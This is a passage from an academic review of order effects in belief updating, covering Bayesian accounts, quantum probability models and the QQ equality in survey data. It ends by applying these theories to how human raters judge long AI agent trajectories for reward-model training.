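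Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) showed in *Base-Rate Neglect* that, over long periods, this makes recent items dominate and prevents the person from ever becoming certain, however much evidence arrives. With a weight of 0.9, an endless run of blue cards would convince someone only as much as ten blue cards would convince a Bayesian. A realistic stream from Deck A also contains orange cards, so the person's log odds average only 0.81, which corresponds to 69%, and keep fluctuating around that value, whereas a Bayesian would become practically certain.

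Weak supporting evidence can therefore also lower a strong belief. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a hypothesis, which is a log odds of 2.20. A weight of 0.9 reduces this to 1.98, so any item that adds less than 0.22 leaves the person less sure than before. Benjamin and colleagues find signs of this in an experiment by Griffin and Tversky. People learned that a coin had a 90% chance of being biased toward heads and that six of ten spins had come up heads. Their median answer was 70%, although the spins should have raised the probability to 95%.

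Base-rate neglect cannot explain every case in which supporting evidence lowers belief. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks were longer or shorter on average than a midpoint. A contestant with a known interest in one answer showed them one stick. When that stick gave only weak support, the 485 participants who expected contestants to show their best evidence moved against the contestant, to an average of 35 on a 100-point scale. The other 238 stayed at an average of 50. Participants started from a neutral position, so they had no prior to neglect. They appear to have inferred that the contestant had nothing better to show, as McKenzie and colleagues proposed for weak legal cases.

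### Two tests of sequential neglect

Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, ran two online studies with 151 and 116 people after exclusions. Participants saw eight beads drawn from one of two boxes and estimated the probability of each box before the first bead and after every bead. The majority color made up 51%, 60% or 90% of the beads in a box. Each sequence had a counterpart with the same beads in reverse order. Earlier beads stayed on the screen, and participants earned more if a randomly chosen answer was accurate.

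Both studies found recency. Final estimates for the correct box were higher when the beads that favored it came late, and the difference grew as those beads became more concentrated at one end of the sequence. In the first study, people also changed their log odds less after a bead that agreed with their belief than after one that disagreed. A weight below 1 predicts this, because the discount pulls the belief back toward 50%, which works against an agreeing bead.

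Participants with lower prior weights showed more recency, with a correlation of −0.60 in the first study. The weights and the recency scores came from the same answers, so the correlation shows that the equation describes people consistently but does not establish a cause. Individuals varied widely, and some had prior weights above 1, which give early items more influence.

For the second study, Ashinoff and colleagues recruited people who scored high or low on a questionnaire about unusual beliefs. High scorers had lower prior weights than low scorers but did not show measurably stronger recency.

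The researchers then pooled all 267 participants to ask why people neglect their priors. One possibility was that participants suspected the box could change, despite being told it would not. The other was that people have only imprecise access to their own beliefs, in which case they should rely on those beliefs less. In a simple version of this account, the best weight on a belief is V/(V + N), where V is the variance of a person's true log odds across situations and N is the variance of the noise. If V is nine times N, the weight is 0.9.

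The two accounts differ on how consistent people's answers should be. Someone with a noisier sense of their own belief should give more varied answers to identical stretches of beads. People with lower prior weights answered less consistently, with a correlation of −0.46. The version of the changing-world account that Ashinoff and colleagues simulated does not predict this relationship, although they could not rule out all such accounts. Carelessness could also make answers inconsistent, but adding random error to simulated answers did not produce misleadingly low weights.

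Benjamin and colleagues also point out that base-rate neglect discounts old evidence each time a new item arrives, whereas a Bayesian in a changing world discounts it according to how much the world is likely to have changed. Suppose an engineer takes ten readings from a machine, either within ten minutes or over ten weeks. Under base-rate neglect, the first reading has the same reduced weight in both cases. But an engineer who expects the machine to wear out should discount that reading far more over ten weeks.

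Neglecting priors also differs from forgetting earlier evidence. Suppose an interviewer asks five employees, one at a time, whether they support a plan, to learn whether most of them do. If the first three all support it, an interviewer who neglects priors can still be certain of the answer because they remember the first two interviews and know what they imply, whereas one who had forgotten either interview could not be certain.

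### Misreading evidence that conflicts with a belief

In 1999 Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag proposed a model that produces primacy. A person considers two hypotheses and currently favors one. When evidence supports the other, the person sometimes misreads it as support for the favorite. Otherwise the person applies Bayes' rule, without realizing that they have misread anything.

Suppose that someone sees Sarnoff's cards in poor light and misreads 30% of those that conflict with their current belief. After three blue cards and then three orange ones, they should be back at 50%, but they get there only if they read all three orange cards correctly, which has a probability of 0.7³, or 34%. The rest of the time, they still favor Deck A, or Deck B if the orange cards came first.

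More evidence may not correct the mistake. Suppose the deck is really A, but a chance run of orange cards has led the person to favor B. Of the cards that follow, 40% are orange and 60% are blue, but the person sees 30% of the blue ones as orange. About 58% of the cards look orange, so on average the false belief grows stronger. The person can become nearly certain that the deck is B, unlike someone with base-rate neglect, who never becomes certain of anything.

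The two biases have opposite effects, and Benjamin and colleagues note that a prior weight above 1 can approximate the misreading. But they expect misreading mainly when evidence is ambiguous, so a job candidate's answer is easier to misread than a clearly visible bead. Consistent with this, Bond and colleagues found that people with a favorable first impression of a product rated later information more favorably.

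### Counting the same evidence twice

An observer can reasonably use an existing belief to interpret ambiguous evidence. If dots have mostly moved left so far, the next ambiguous moment of motion is probably leftward too. But the observer makes a mistake if they then add this interpretation to the running total as though it were all new evidence, because the earlier motion counts once in the total and again through its influence on the interpretation.

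In *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021) propose that the brain doesn't fully subtract the influence of its expectation before adding each new item of evidence. An exact calculation would subtract all of it, but in their simulations, approximate methods subtract too little. If each step adds back 10% of the current log odds, the first of ten items has about 2.4 times (1.1⁹) the influence of the last.

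The theory predicts that if each moment is hard to see but almost always points to the right answer, earlier moments create a strong expectation about the next one, and double counting produces primacy. If each moment is clear but often points the wrong way, the expectation is weak, and any leak in the running total can produce recency.

Lange and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who watched ten brief images and judged whether most of them tilted left or right. The images were blurred but nearly all tilted the same way in one condition, and were clear but tilted in mixed directions in the other. All 12 gave relatively more weight to late images in the clear, mixed condition than in the blurred, consistent one, and the shift was statistically significant in 9 of them individually.

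Stopping at a bound could also produce primacy with the blurred images, so the researchers fitted a model with both a bound and a running total that could amplify or leak. Removing the amplification eliminated about 99% of the primacy, while removing the bound eliminated about 18%. These effects overlap because an amplified total reaches a bound sooner. Other theories, such as Usher and McClelland's mutual inhibition, also include amplification, so the stronger support for double counting is that the same people changed their weighting when the type of uncertainty changed.

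This may help explain why Kiani's monkeys showed primacy while Brunton's rats weighted evidence almost evenly. Weak dot motion is hard to see at any moment, but its overall direction is constant. Clicks are easy to hear, but a single click is a poor guide to which side will have more. Lange and colleagues found that earlier studies roughly followed this pattern, although they classified the studies by judgment rather than measurement.

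In their simulations, a moderate leak also made choices more accurate when double counting was strong, because it offset the double counting. When the leak was tuned for the best accuracy in each condition, the model weighted early and late evidence equally. Recency in one task may therefore come from a correction that would be useful in another.

### Ruling out possibilities too early

Primacy can also arise when a person starts with several priors and drops those that fit the early evidence badly. In Kovach's model of this process, called partial Bayesian updating, the person drops a prior if the probability it gave to the evidence is less than a fraction ρ of the probability given by the best-fitting prior.

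In a simplified example, three advisers put the probability of Deck A at 90%, 50% and 10%, and ρ is 0.8. Their forecasts imply a 58%, 50% and 42% chance that the first card will be blue. If it is blue, the person keeps only the advisers who gave blue a probability of at least 0.8 × 58%, or 46.4%, and permanently discards the third adviser's opinion. If the next card is orange, both remaining advisers pass the test. The two cards cancel out, so the person is left with estimates of 90% and 50%. If the orange card comes first instead, the person discards the first adviser's opinion and ends with estimates of 50% and 10%.

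A person who kept all three priors would end with the same range in either order. Kovach shows that only a threshold of zero, which never discards a prior, guarantees that order has no effect. The model describes a compromise between caution and the desire to reach a conclusion, and it allows a lower threshold for less reliable information. But it is a theory of consistent choice, and Kovach does not test whether people behave this way. The model also cannot easily explain primacy in tasks that give people a single, known prior, such as two equally likely decks.

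Early beliefs may also influence which evidence people look for. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, argue that choosing sources close to one's current belief can be the best policy. In their example, someone who wants to know whether energy prices will rise must choose a newspaper. Each source is informative but inconclusive, and the best one minimizes the expected probability of picking the wrong hypothesis. A neutral source is best when the hypotheses are equally likely, but as one hypothesis becomes more probable, the best source is closer to that hypothesis.

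When the person chooses the best source for each sample, the probability of error falls exponentially with the number of samples. With the settings in Brody and colleagues' illustrations, confidence in the favored hypothesis rises from 50% to 69%, 76% and 81% over three samples, whatever the answers are. The latest answer always determines the favored hypothesis. Choosing agreeable sources does not produce primacy in this model, because one contrary answer reverses the conclusion.

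The result relies on quantum probability, which allows sources whose answers have no joint probability distribution, so it does not show that the same policy is best for ordinary sources. It is also only about choosing evidence, so it cannot justify misreading evidence or explain primacy when an experimenter has chosen the items.

### Separating adaptation from processing limits

The explanations make different predictions about what should strengthen or weaken an order effect.

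| Explanation | Direction | What should weaken the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting the source to change | Recency | Learning that the source is stable |
| Imprecise access to one's own belief | Recency | A precise reminder of that belief |
| Misreading conflicting evidence | Primacy | Less ambiguous items |
| Counting expectations twice | Primacy | Clearer items that predict one another less well |
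| Discarding priors | Primacy | A single, known prior |

Training provides some evidence on the first explanation. In experiments by Wang, Johnson and Zhang with a tactical task, recency appeared early in training, then weakened and disappeared. A computer model of learning showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues concluded that people who know little about how uncertain an environment is and how it changes rely on expectations that they revise with experience. However, order effects persisted despite feedback in the three plane-classification experiments in *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision*. Training also gives people practice with the evidence, so a decline in recency does not prove that expectations about change caused the recency.

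A more direct test would vary the true rate of change and the time between items separately, and ask people how likely they think a change is. If recency is an adaptation to change, position weights should follow those beliefs and become equal once people are convinced that nothing can change. If the weights stay unequal even when people are convinced of this, are paid for accuracy and have had plenty of practice, a processing limit is more likely. Repeating identical sequences would also help, because noise in a person's belief should make their answers to the same sequence vary.

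The results so far suggest that order effects are partly adaptive and partly due to cognitive limits. People in Glaze's experiments adjusted in the right direction but less than half as far as they should have. A sensible policy can also be a response to a limit. For example, discounting a noisy memory is reasonable, but a person with a better memory would not need to.

Whether recency is correct depends on the question people are asked as well as on whether the environment changes. In Rottman and Zhang's 24-day experiment, the medicine's effect changed halfway through. Recent days were the better guide to whether people should keep taking it, but to judge its average effect over all 24 days, they should have weighted every day equally.

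In a stable world, a rule designed for change wastes evidence, and the loss grows with the length of the series. Suppose all items are equally informative, with independent errors, and someone uses a prior weight of 0.9. After 10 items, their weighted total distinguishes the two hypotheses about as well as 9.2 equally weighted items would. After 100 items, it does only about as well as 19 would, and further evidence would not improve it.

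## Quantum probability models of order effects

Bayesian explanations of order effects keep the ordinary rules of probability and add assumptions, such as a source that can change, a discounted prior or a misread item. Quantum probability models use different rules, under which order can matter without these added assumptions. Physicists developed these rules in the 1920s because the result of one measurement could depend on which measurements came before it. Psychologists borrow only the mathematics. Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, do not claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

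### Belief as a direction

These models represent a person's belief as an arrow of length one (a unit vector) and, in the simplest case, each answer to a question as a direction. They model judgment as projecting the arrow onto the answer's direction. The probability of the answer is the squared length of the projection, which equals cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the belief and the answer. Once the person has answered, the belief points in the direction of that answer.

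Suppose the belief points at 0 degrees, "yes" to question A is at 30 degrees, and "yes" to question B is at 60 degrees. Each "no" is at a right angle to its "yes". If A comes first, the probability of "yes" is cos²30°, or 0.75. A "yes" moves the belief to 30 degrees, which is 30 degrees from "yes" to B, so the probability of a second "yes" is also 0.75. The probability of both is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

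If B comes first, the probability of "yes" to B is cos²60°, or 0.25. A "yes" moves the belief to 60 degrees, and the probability of "yes" to A is then 0.75. The probability of "yes" to both is therefore 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The table gives all the combinations of answers.

| Answers | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| Yes to A, no to B | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
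| No to A, yes to B | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| No to both | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |

The order matters because the two questions use different axes. Quantum theorists call such questions incompatible. If both questions used the same axes, order would make no difference and the model would give the same probabilities as ordinary probability theory. In models with more dimensions, an answer can be a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single direction, but the projection works the same way.

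Psychologically, people consider incompatible questions from different points of view. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, expect questions to be incompatible mainly when the combination is unfamiliar and people have to construct an answer on the spot. With enough experience, people may be able to consider both questions from a single point of view, which would remove the order effect. Consistent with this, *A Quantum Framework for Probabilistic Inference* reports that as people became familiar with a task, classical representations described their judgments better.

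### Updating on evidence

Jennifer Trueblood and Jerome Busemeyer extended this idea from answering questions to learning from evidence. In their quantum inference model, a juror's belief has four components, one for each combination of guilty or innocent with positive evidence (which points toward guilt) or negative evidence. The square of each component is the probability of that combination.

When the prosecution presents its case, the juror adopts the prosecution's point of view, which rotates the axes and changes all four components. The juror then drops the two components with negative evidence and rescales the others so that their squares add up to 1. If the remaining components are 0.7 for guilty and 0.5 for innocent before rescaling, the probability of guilt is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.25), or 66%. When the defense speaks, the juror rotates to the defense's point of view and keeps only the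 components with negative evidence.

Without the rotations, this procedure would be ordinary Bayesian updating, which also rules out possibilities and rescales the rest. The rotations make the result depend on the order of the evidence, and because the last point of view has the most influence, the model produces a recency effect.

The quantum model also requires people to keep track of much less. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* compares it with a classical model for one effect with several possible causes. With ten causes, the classical model needs 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations, while the quantum model still needs only four dimensions.

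### The jury experiment

Trueblood and Busemeyer tested the model on 291 undergraduates. Busemeyer and Pothos's 2011 paper describes the experiment in detail. Each student read eight short, fictitious cases of robbery, larceny or burglary, and judged the probability of guilt before any evidence, after one side's case and again after the other's. Each side's case was either weak or strong. In one example, the strong prosecution was three sentences long and the weak defense was one.

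The average belief in guilt started at 46%. All four combinations of weak and strong cases produced recency effects of 9 to 15 percentage points.

Busemeyer and colleagues fitted two models to the 12 average judgments that followed evidence. Each model had four free parameters, one for each type of case. The quantum model had a total squared error of 0.0058, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points. The estimation-mode version of the belief-adjustment model, which averages the evidence, had a total squared error of 0.0704 and a typical error of nearly 8 points.

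This comparison uses the averaging version of the belief-adjustment model, which makes the model look worse than it is. Jurors are more likely to use evaluation mode, in which they code evidence as for or against guilt. Busemeyer and colleagues chose the averaging version because it had done better on a different kind of probability judgment. They state that the quantum model also fitted better than the evaluation-mode version, which adds evidence, but they do not give that version's error. Fitting the adding version to the same 12 averages, with one strength for each type of case, gives a total squared error of about 0.0059, almost the same as the quantum model's.

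The next table compares the recency effects, in percentage points.

| Prosecution and defense | Observed | Quantum model | Estimation mode | Evaluation mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and weak | 10 | 14 | 4 | 5 |
| Weak and strong | 10 | 8 | 13 | 11 |
| Strong and weak | 9 | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| Strong and strong | 15 | 18 | 32 | 22 |

The quantum model fits the recency effects more closely overall, especially when both cases are strong. Most of its error comes from the judgment after a strong prosecution alone, where it predicts a belief in guilt of 87%, compared with an actual average of 80.5%.

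Trueblood and Busemeyer therefore ran a second experiment, using extreme evidence, to distinguish the quantum model from the evaluation-mode version. They concluded that the quantum model could account for the results but the adding rule had difficulty doing so. The quantum model also fitted the data of McKenzie and colleagues better than a more complex belief-adjustment model with a free reference point.

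These results make the quantum model a serious competitor, but its developers ran all of the comparisons. Two models with the same number of parameters can also differ in how many patterns they can fit, and Busemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the relative complexity of the two models they compared is unknown.

### Survey questions and the QQ equality

The best-known evidence for quantum models comes from opinion polls in which respondents receive the same questions in different orders. These question-order effects differ from order effects in evidence because respondents learn nothing new between the questions.

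In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Al Gore was. Half heard the Clinton question first. Clinton's "yes" rate was 50% when his question came first and 57% when it came second, while Gore's was 68% and 60%. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each was asked about first, but 3 points when each was asked about second.

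A quantum model can reproduce this pattern, but so can many other models with enough adjustable parameters. Wang and Busemeyer therefore derived the QQ equality, a prediction with no adjustable parameters. They predicted that the share of people who give different answers to the two questions should be the same in both orders.

To derive it, let S be the belief, P the projection onto "yes" to question A, and Q the projection onto "yes" to question B. The projections onto "no" are 1 − P and 1 − Q. Projecting twice onto the same answer has the same result as projecting once, so PP = P. The squared length of a projection QV is V·QV, where the dot is the inner product. It follows that:

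probability of yes to A, then no to B = S·(P − PQP)S

probability of no to A, then yes to B = S·(Q − PQ − QP + PQP)S

The PQP terms cancel when we add the two lines:

probability of different answers = S·(P + Q − PQ − QP)S

Swapping P and Q leaves this expression unchanged, so the total is the same whichever question comes first. In the example with angles of 30 and 60 degrees, it is 0.25 in both orders. The derivation works for any number of dimensions.

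The Gallup poll fits the prediction closely. The next table gives the results for people who answered "yes" or "no" to both questions.

| Answers | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |

Before rounding, the two middle rows add up to 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. The order mainly moved people between "yes to both" and "no to both".

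The same table rules out the simplest quantum model, which represents each answer as a single direction. In that model, the probability of a second "yes" after a first depends only on the angle between the two "yes" directions, so it must be the same in either order. But about 92% of people who said "yes" to Clinton first then said "yes" to Gore, while only 74% of those who said "yes" to Gore first then said "yes" to Clinton. To allow this difference, a quantum model must use subspaces of more than one dimension.

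The equality also held in a poll about Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, in which the gap between the two men was wider when each was asked about second. It failed in a poll on whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. About 34% of people gave different answers to the two questions when the Rose question came first, compared with 19% when the Jackson question did. Wang and Busemeyer point out that the pollsters gave background information about each player just before asking about him. The derivation assumes that only the first answer changes the person's belief between the two questions, so it does not apply to this poll.

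A single poll of about 900 people could easily miss a difference of a few points. Wang, Solloway and colleagues therefore tested the equality on many national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and found strong support for it (*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, 2014). According to Inside Science, four of the 70 surveys came from Gallup, and the Pew Research Center conducted the other 66 between 2001 and 2011.

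This is an impressive result for a prediction with no free parameters. However, the equality holds automatically when question order has no effect, so only surveys with a clear order effect provide a strong test.

### Classical models of the same surveys

Wang and Busemeyer argue that Bayesian models cannot explain question-order effects without treating the order as an extra event, which only redescribes the result. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) offers a Bayesian network account that avoids this, in which each question works like an experiment where people examine their own beliefs. If they believe that the answers to two questions are correlated, thinking about the first provides information about the second. For example, someone who decides that Clinton is honest may take this as a reason to trust Gore.

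This account has fewer parameters than the quantum model and specifies which prior beliefs limit the order effect. But it does not necessarily satisfy the QQ equality, so it has to accommodate the survey results rather than predict them.

Other classical models do satisfy the equality. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion on both questions, answers the first one honestly and sometimes changes the second answer. Let D be the share of people whose two opinions differ. If such people change their second answer with probability f, and people whose opinions match do so with probability g, the share of people who give different answers is:

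D(1 − f) + (1 − D)g

This is the same in both orders if f and g do not depend on which question came first. The model can still produce an order effect. Suppose some people trust Gore but not Clinton, and want to sound consistent. They say "no" to both if the Clinton question comes first and "yes" to both if the Gore question does. If about 7% of people behave this way, the model reproduces the main change in the Gallup table, where "yes to both" rose by 7.3 points and "no to both" fell by 7.6.

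The QQ equality therefore rules out many models, but it does not show that a quantum model is correct. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014) argue in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* that a model needs certain symmetries to satisfy the equality, and that quantum theory is only one way of obtaining them.

Memory could explain why answering one question changes the answer to the next. In ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking, memories become easier to retrieve after recent use. Someone who has just recalled reasons to distrust Clinton may recall them again when judging Gore. This would pull the second answer toward the first, but it would not guarantee the QQ equality, which also requires the first question to affect the second in a suitably symmetrical way.

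### Identities that noisy judgments obey

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts have challenged quantum models using a different set of predictions. In their theory, people estimate a probability by counting examples in memory, and misread each example with a small probability, d. If the true probability is p, the average estimate is:

(1 − 2d)p + d

With d = 0.1, people estimate a 90% probability as 82% and a 10% probability as 18%. Each estimate is biased, but the biases cancel out in some combinations. One is the addition law of ordinary probability theory:

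P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

The noise adds d to each estimate. Two estimates are added and two are subtracted, so the d terms cancel. People's average estimates tend to satisfy this law, even though the individual estimates are biased.

Quantum models do not generally predict that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equals zero. In the example with angles of 30 and 60 degrees, P(A) is 0.75 and P(B) is 0.25. If people consider A first, P(A and B) is 0.5625 and P(A or B) is 0.8125, so the total is −0.375. If they consider B first when judging "A or B", the total is zero with these angles but not with most others. Assuming that the two events are compatible restores the addition law but removes the order effect.

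The noise does not cancel in some other identities. For example, the estimates for "A and B" and "A and not B" should add up to d more than the estimate for A. Experiments on such identities found the deviations that the noise theory predicts, whereas the quantum model had predicted none.

However, the noise theory needs a further assumption to explain why question order matters, because random misreading is the same whichever question comes first.

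### Repeated answers

Suppose a pollster asks someone whether Clinton is honest, then whether Gore is, and then asks about Clinton again. Most people would probably repeat their first answer. But in a simple quantum model, answering the question about Gore moves the person's belief away from their first answer, so their second answer about Clinton becomes uncertain.

If "yes" to A is at 30 degrees and "yes" to B is at 60 degrees, someone who has said "yes" to A has a 75% chance of saying "yes" to B. If they do, they have a 75% chance of saying "yes" to A again. If they say "no" to B, that chance is 25%. The total probability that they repeat their first answer is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%.

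Khrennikov and colleagues, including Busemeyer, prove that if people always repeat their answers, the standard quantum model allows no order effect, even with different angles or more dimensions. A widely used generalization of the model has the same limitation. The researchers had no experimental data on repeated answers, but expected that most people would not contradict themselves.

Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested that expectation with 325 people and 12 pairs of issues. Participants rated issue A from 0 to 100, then issue B, then A again. To discourage participants from repeating their first rating, the researchers gave them three-digit numbers to memorize and asked what they thought "at this moment".

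Many ratings did change. Busemeyer and Wang calculated the standard deviation of each participant's rating changes across the 12 issues. It averaged about 10 points, but was above 15 for a quarter of participants and below 3.5 for another quarter. The two ratings of A also agreed less when A and B were less closely correlated, as the quantum model predicts.

This shows that opinions can shift within a minute, but not that the question about B caused the shift. People may not place a slider in the same position twice, and the experiment had no condition in which they rated A twice with an unrelated task in between. Noisier ratings on some topics could also weaken both correlations. The original objection concerned "yes" and "no" answers, and Busemeyer and Wang's model, which uses a fine rating scale, predicts that people will rarely switch sides.

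Another response is to change the mathematics so that the effect of answering a question no longer has to be a simple projection. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019) take this approach in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, which allows order effects and repeated answers in the same model. Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025), in *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, recommend such models for judgments that involve memory and conscious thought.

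These models solve the problem of repeated answers, but they can either satisfy or violate the QQ equality, so they give up the prediction that made the original model so testable. Fuyama and colleagues see some advantage in this flexibility, since some data on aesthetic perception violate the equality. By contrast, the review *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* describes the equality as confirmed across attitude, perception and memory tasks.

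### From two questions to a long series of evidence

The survey results do not apply to evidence presented in sequence, because the QQ equality requires that people learn nothing new between two judgments, and each item of evidence is new information. The Rose and Jackson poll shows that even a sentence of background can break the equality.

Quantum models of updating therefore have much less supporting evidence. It comes mainly from tasks with two blocks of information, such as the jury experiment and the physicians' diagnoses. Busemeyer and colleagues also developed a quantum model for continuous evidence, but each trial of their moving-dots experiment lasted only seconds.

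The four-parameter jury model also has trouble with a long series of evidence. Suppose the prosecution presents two strong items in a row. The model uses the same rotation for both, so after the first item the juror already has the point of view needed for the second and has already dropped the components with negative evidence. Projecting again changes nothing, so the second item has no effect, and neither do any more strong prosecution items that follow it. To describe 20 similar items, the model would need a separate point of view for each one, or a rule for how belief changes between items.

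The choice would determine what the model predicts. Separate points of view would need more parameters, and the position weights would depend on how those points of view relate to one another. The jury experiment had only two positions, so nobody has used it to estimate such weights. The model also does not establish whether recency should grow, fade or turn into primacy as a series gets longer.

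The idea that familiarity makes questions compatible is easier to test, because it implies that order effects should shrink when people have often seen the same types of evidence together. But experienced auditors, whose work includes weighing good signs against bad ones, have shown clear recency. Supporters could reply that the particular combination of evidence was new to the auditors. To test that reply, researchers would need to measure people's familiarity with a combination before looking at the order effect.

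## What the theories predict for raters of long agent trajectories

An AI agent works on a task by repeatedly taking an action, such as editing a file or opening a web page, and observing the result. The record of these actions and observations for one task is an agent trajectory, or run. Raters are people who read or watch runs and judge them, for example by scoring a run, choosing the better of two, or marking the step where a run went wrong. Developers can use these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts how good a behavior is, and then train agents to do what the reward model scores highly.

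Agent runs are much longer than the series in most experiments on order effects. The 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) average 156 recorded steps, whereas Sarnoff's participants saw four cards. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions. Summarizing several steps together shortened the lists but could hide errors. In interviews for *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), 17 developers said they mostly spot-checked an agent's work. The paper also reports a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as the task went on.

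### How often raters agree

Twenty-two master's and doctoral students annotated the LongRCA runs. They knew that each run had failed, and they had factual summaries written by an AI model to help them navigate it. They had to find the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired, which typically took 30 to 40 minutes per run.

Zhang and colleagues compared 310 pairs of annotations, each pair made independently by two people on the same run. The two people chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. When they disagreed, their choices were within five steps of each other only 17% of the time.

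Annotators also named the part of the system responsible for the failure, such as the planner or the component that looked for accommodation. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 59% of the time when they agreed on the responsible part, but only 4% of the time when they disagreed, with a median gap of 42 steps. Many annotators therefore seem to have explained the failure differently, rather than disagreed about where the same error began.

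Raters agree much more often on whether a run succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two annotators agreed on this for 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. Agreement on the critical step varies more. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 for one set of runs and 0.674 for a set of longer coding runs. The second figure excludes 24 of the 110 coding runs, in which no two of the three annotators chose the same step. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports values from 0.78 to 0.94 for its main labels, but both annotators of each run reviewed a draft by an AI model, which may have made their answers more similar.

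None of these figures measures an order effect. Two raters will agree if they both give too much weight to the end of a run, and raters may disagree only because they understand the task differently. To detect an order effect, researchers would have to vary the position of an error while keeping everything else the same.

### An early error and a late error

Suppose two 50-step runs on the same task each contain one error, at step 5 in the early-error run and at step 45 in the late-error run. The agent never repairs the error, the damage is the same in both runs, and all the other steps are equally good. An accurate rater would score the runs equally. A rater who prefers the early-error run gives the late error more weight, which is recency, and a rater who prefers the late-error run shows primacy.

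Suppose a rater who follows the belief-adjustment model labels every step and starts with a belief of 0.5 that the run is good. Each good step removes 5% of the remaining doubt, and the error removes 40% of the belief. The early-error run ends at 0.94 and the late-error run at 0.67. The late error does more damage because good steps have raised the belief to 0.95 by step 45, so a 40% cut is larger, and only five good steps remain to raise the belief again.

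**Belief adjustment with one final label.** If the rater privately updates after every step, the prediction is the same. If the rater instead adjusts once at the end, with the first step as the anchor, the model predicts no difference between steps 5 and 45, because both are among the later items that the rater combines into a single evaluation. The primacy predicted for short, simple series would appear here only if the rater treated the whole opening of the run as the first item.

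**Memory-based judgment.** A rater who scores the run from memory right after reading it will probably remember the end best, so a late error should count more than an early one. This difference should shrink if the rater scores the run the next day. An error also stands out from routine steps, so raters may recall it wherever it occurred.

If the running total leaks, losing a fixed percentage at each step, the early error fades for 40 steps longer than the late one. With the average weight of 0.88 that Benjamin calculated for existing beliefs, the early error would have only 0.6% as much influence as the late one. That average comes from much shorter series, so the true loss per step is probably smaller.

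**Bound.** A rater may reach a verdict and stop weighing evidence. If 20 good steps convince them that the run is good, the error at step 45 comes too late to affect the verdict, while the error at step 5 still counts.

**Belief in a changing agent.** A rater may think an agent's competence can change during a run, perhaps because it loses track of its instructions as the record grows. If the rater expects a 2% chance of a change at each step, weak beliefs keep about 96% of their log odds from one step to the next. The early error would then have about 20% of the late error's weight, and less if the rater held strong beliefs in between. Giving the early error less weight is sensible when the rater is judging how well the agent is working now, but not when judging how well it did over the whole run.

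| Theory | Run the rater prefers | What would change the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Belief adjustment, label at every step | Early-error | Sensitivity that falls quickly over the run |
| Belief adjustment, one final label | Early-error if the rater updates privately | A single adjustment at the end, or falling sensitivity |
| Memory-based judgment | Early-error | A delay before the label |
| Leak | Early-error | A smaller loss per step |
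| Bound | Late-error | A rater who stays undecided until the end |
| Belief in a changing agent | Early-error | Convincing the rater that the agent is stable |

Most of these theories predict recency, so if raters preferred the run with the early error, researchers could infer little about why. They could learn more by changing one condition at a time. For example, adding a day's delay should mainly affect raters who judge from memory, while telling raters how stable the agent is should make a difference mainly for those who expect the agent to change.

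The table also assumes that raters read from beginning to end. A rater looking for the cause of a failure may instead start with the final result and work backward. If that rater stops at the first plausible error, they will choose a late one, whereas a forward reader with the same habit would choose an early one.

### Why a long, complex run pulls both ways

Agent runs are complex and long. In the belief-adjustment model, complexity pushes raters toward recency even when they give only one label, while declining sensitivity to new evidence over a long run pushes them toward primacy. The model doesn't specify how strong each tendency is.

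The next table repeats the example with three rates of decline. At each rate, the strength of a step, good or bad, falls by a fixed percentage from one step to the next.

| Decline in strength per step | Final belief, early-error run | Final belief, late-error run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 3% | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.77 |

With these figures, the order effect nearly disappears at 3% and turns into primacy at 5%. A difference that a rater could hardly notice from one step to the next therefore reverses the prediction.

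It is also unclear what counts as an item. A rater might treat 150 recorded steps as ten stages, such as reading the instructions, finding the right file and testing a change. Hogarth and Einhorn would count ten items as a short series, so the tendency toward primacy that they predict in long series might not appear.

The evidence from longer series leans toward recency, which professional regulators showed after reading 18 pieces of information. But the average LongRCA run is almost nine times as long, and raters' engagement could decline much further.

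### When the end deserves more weight

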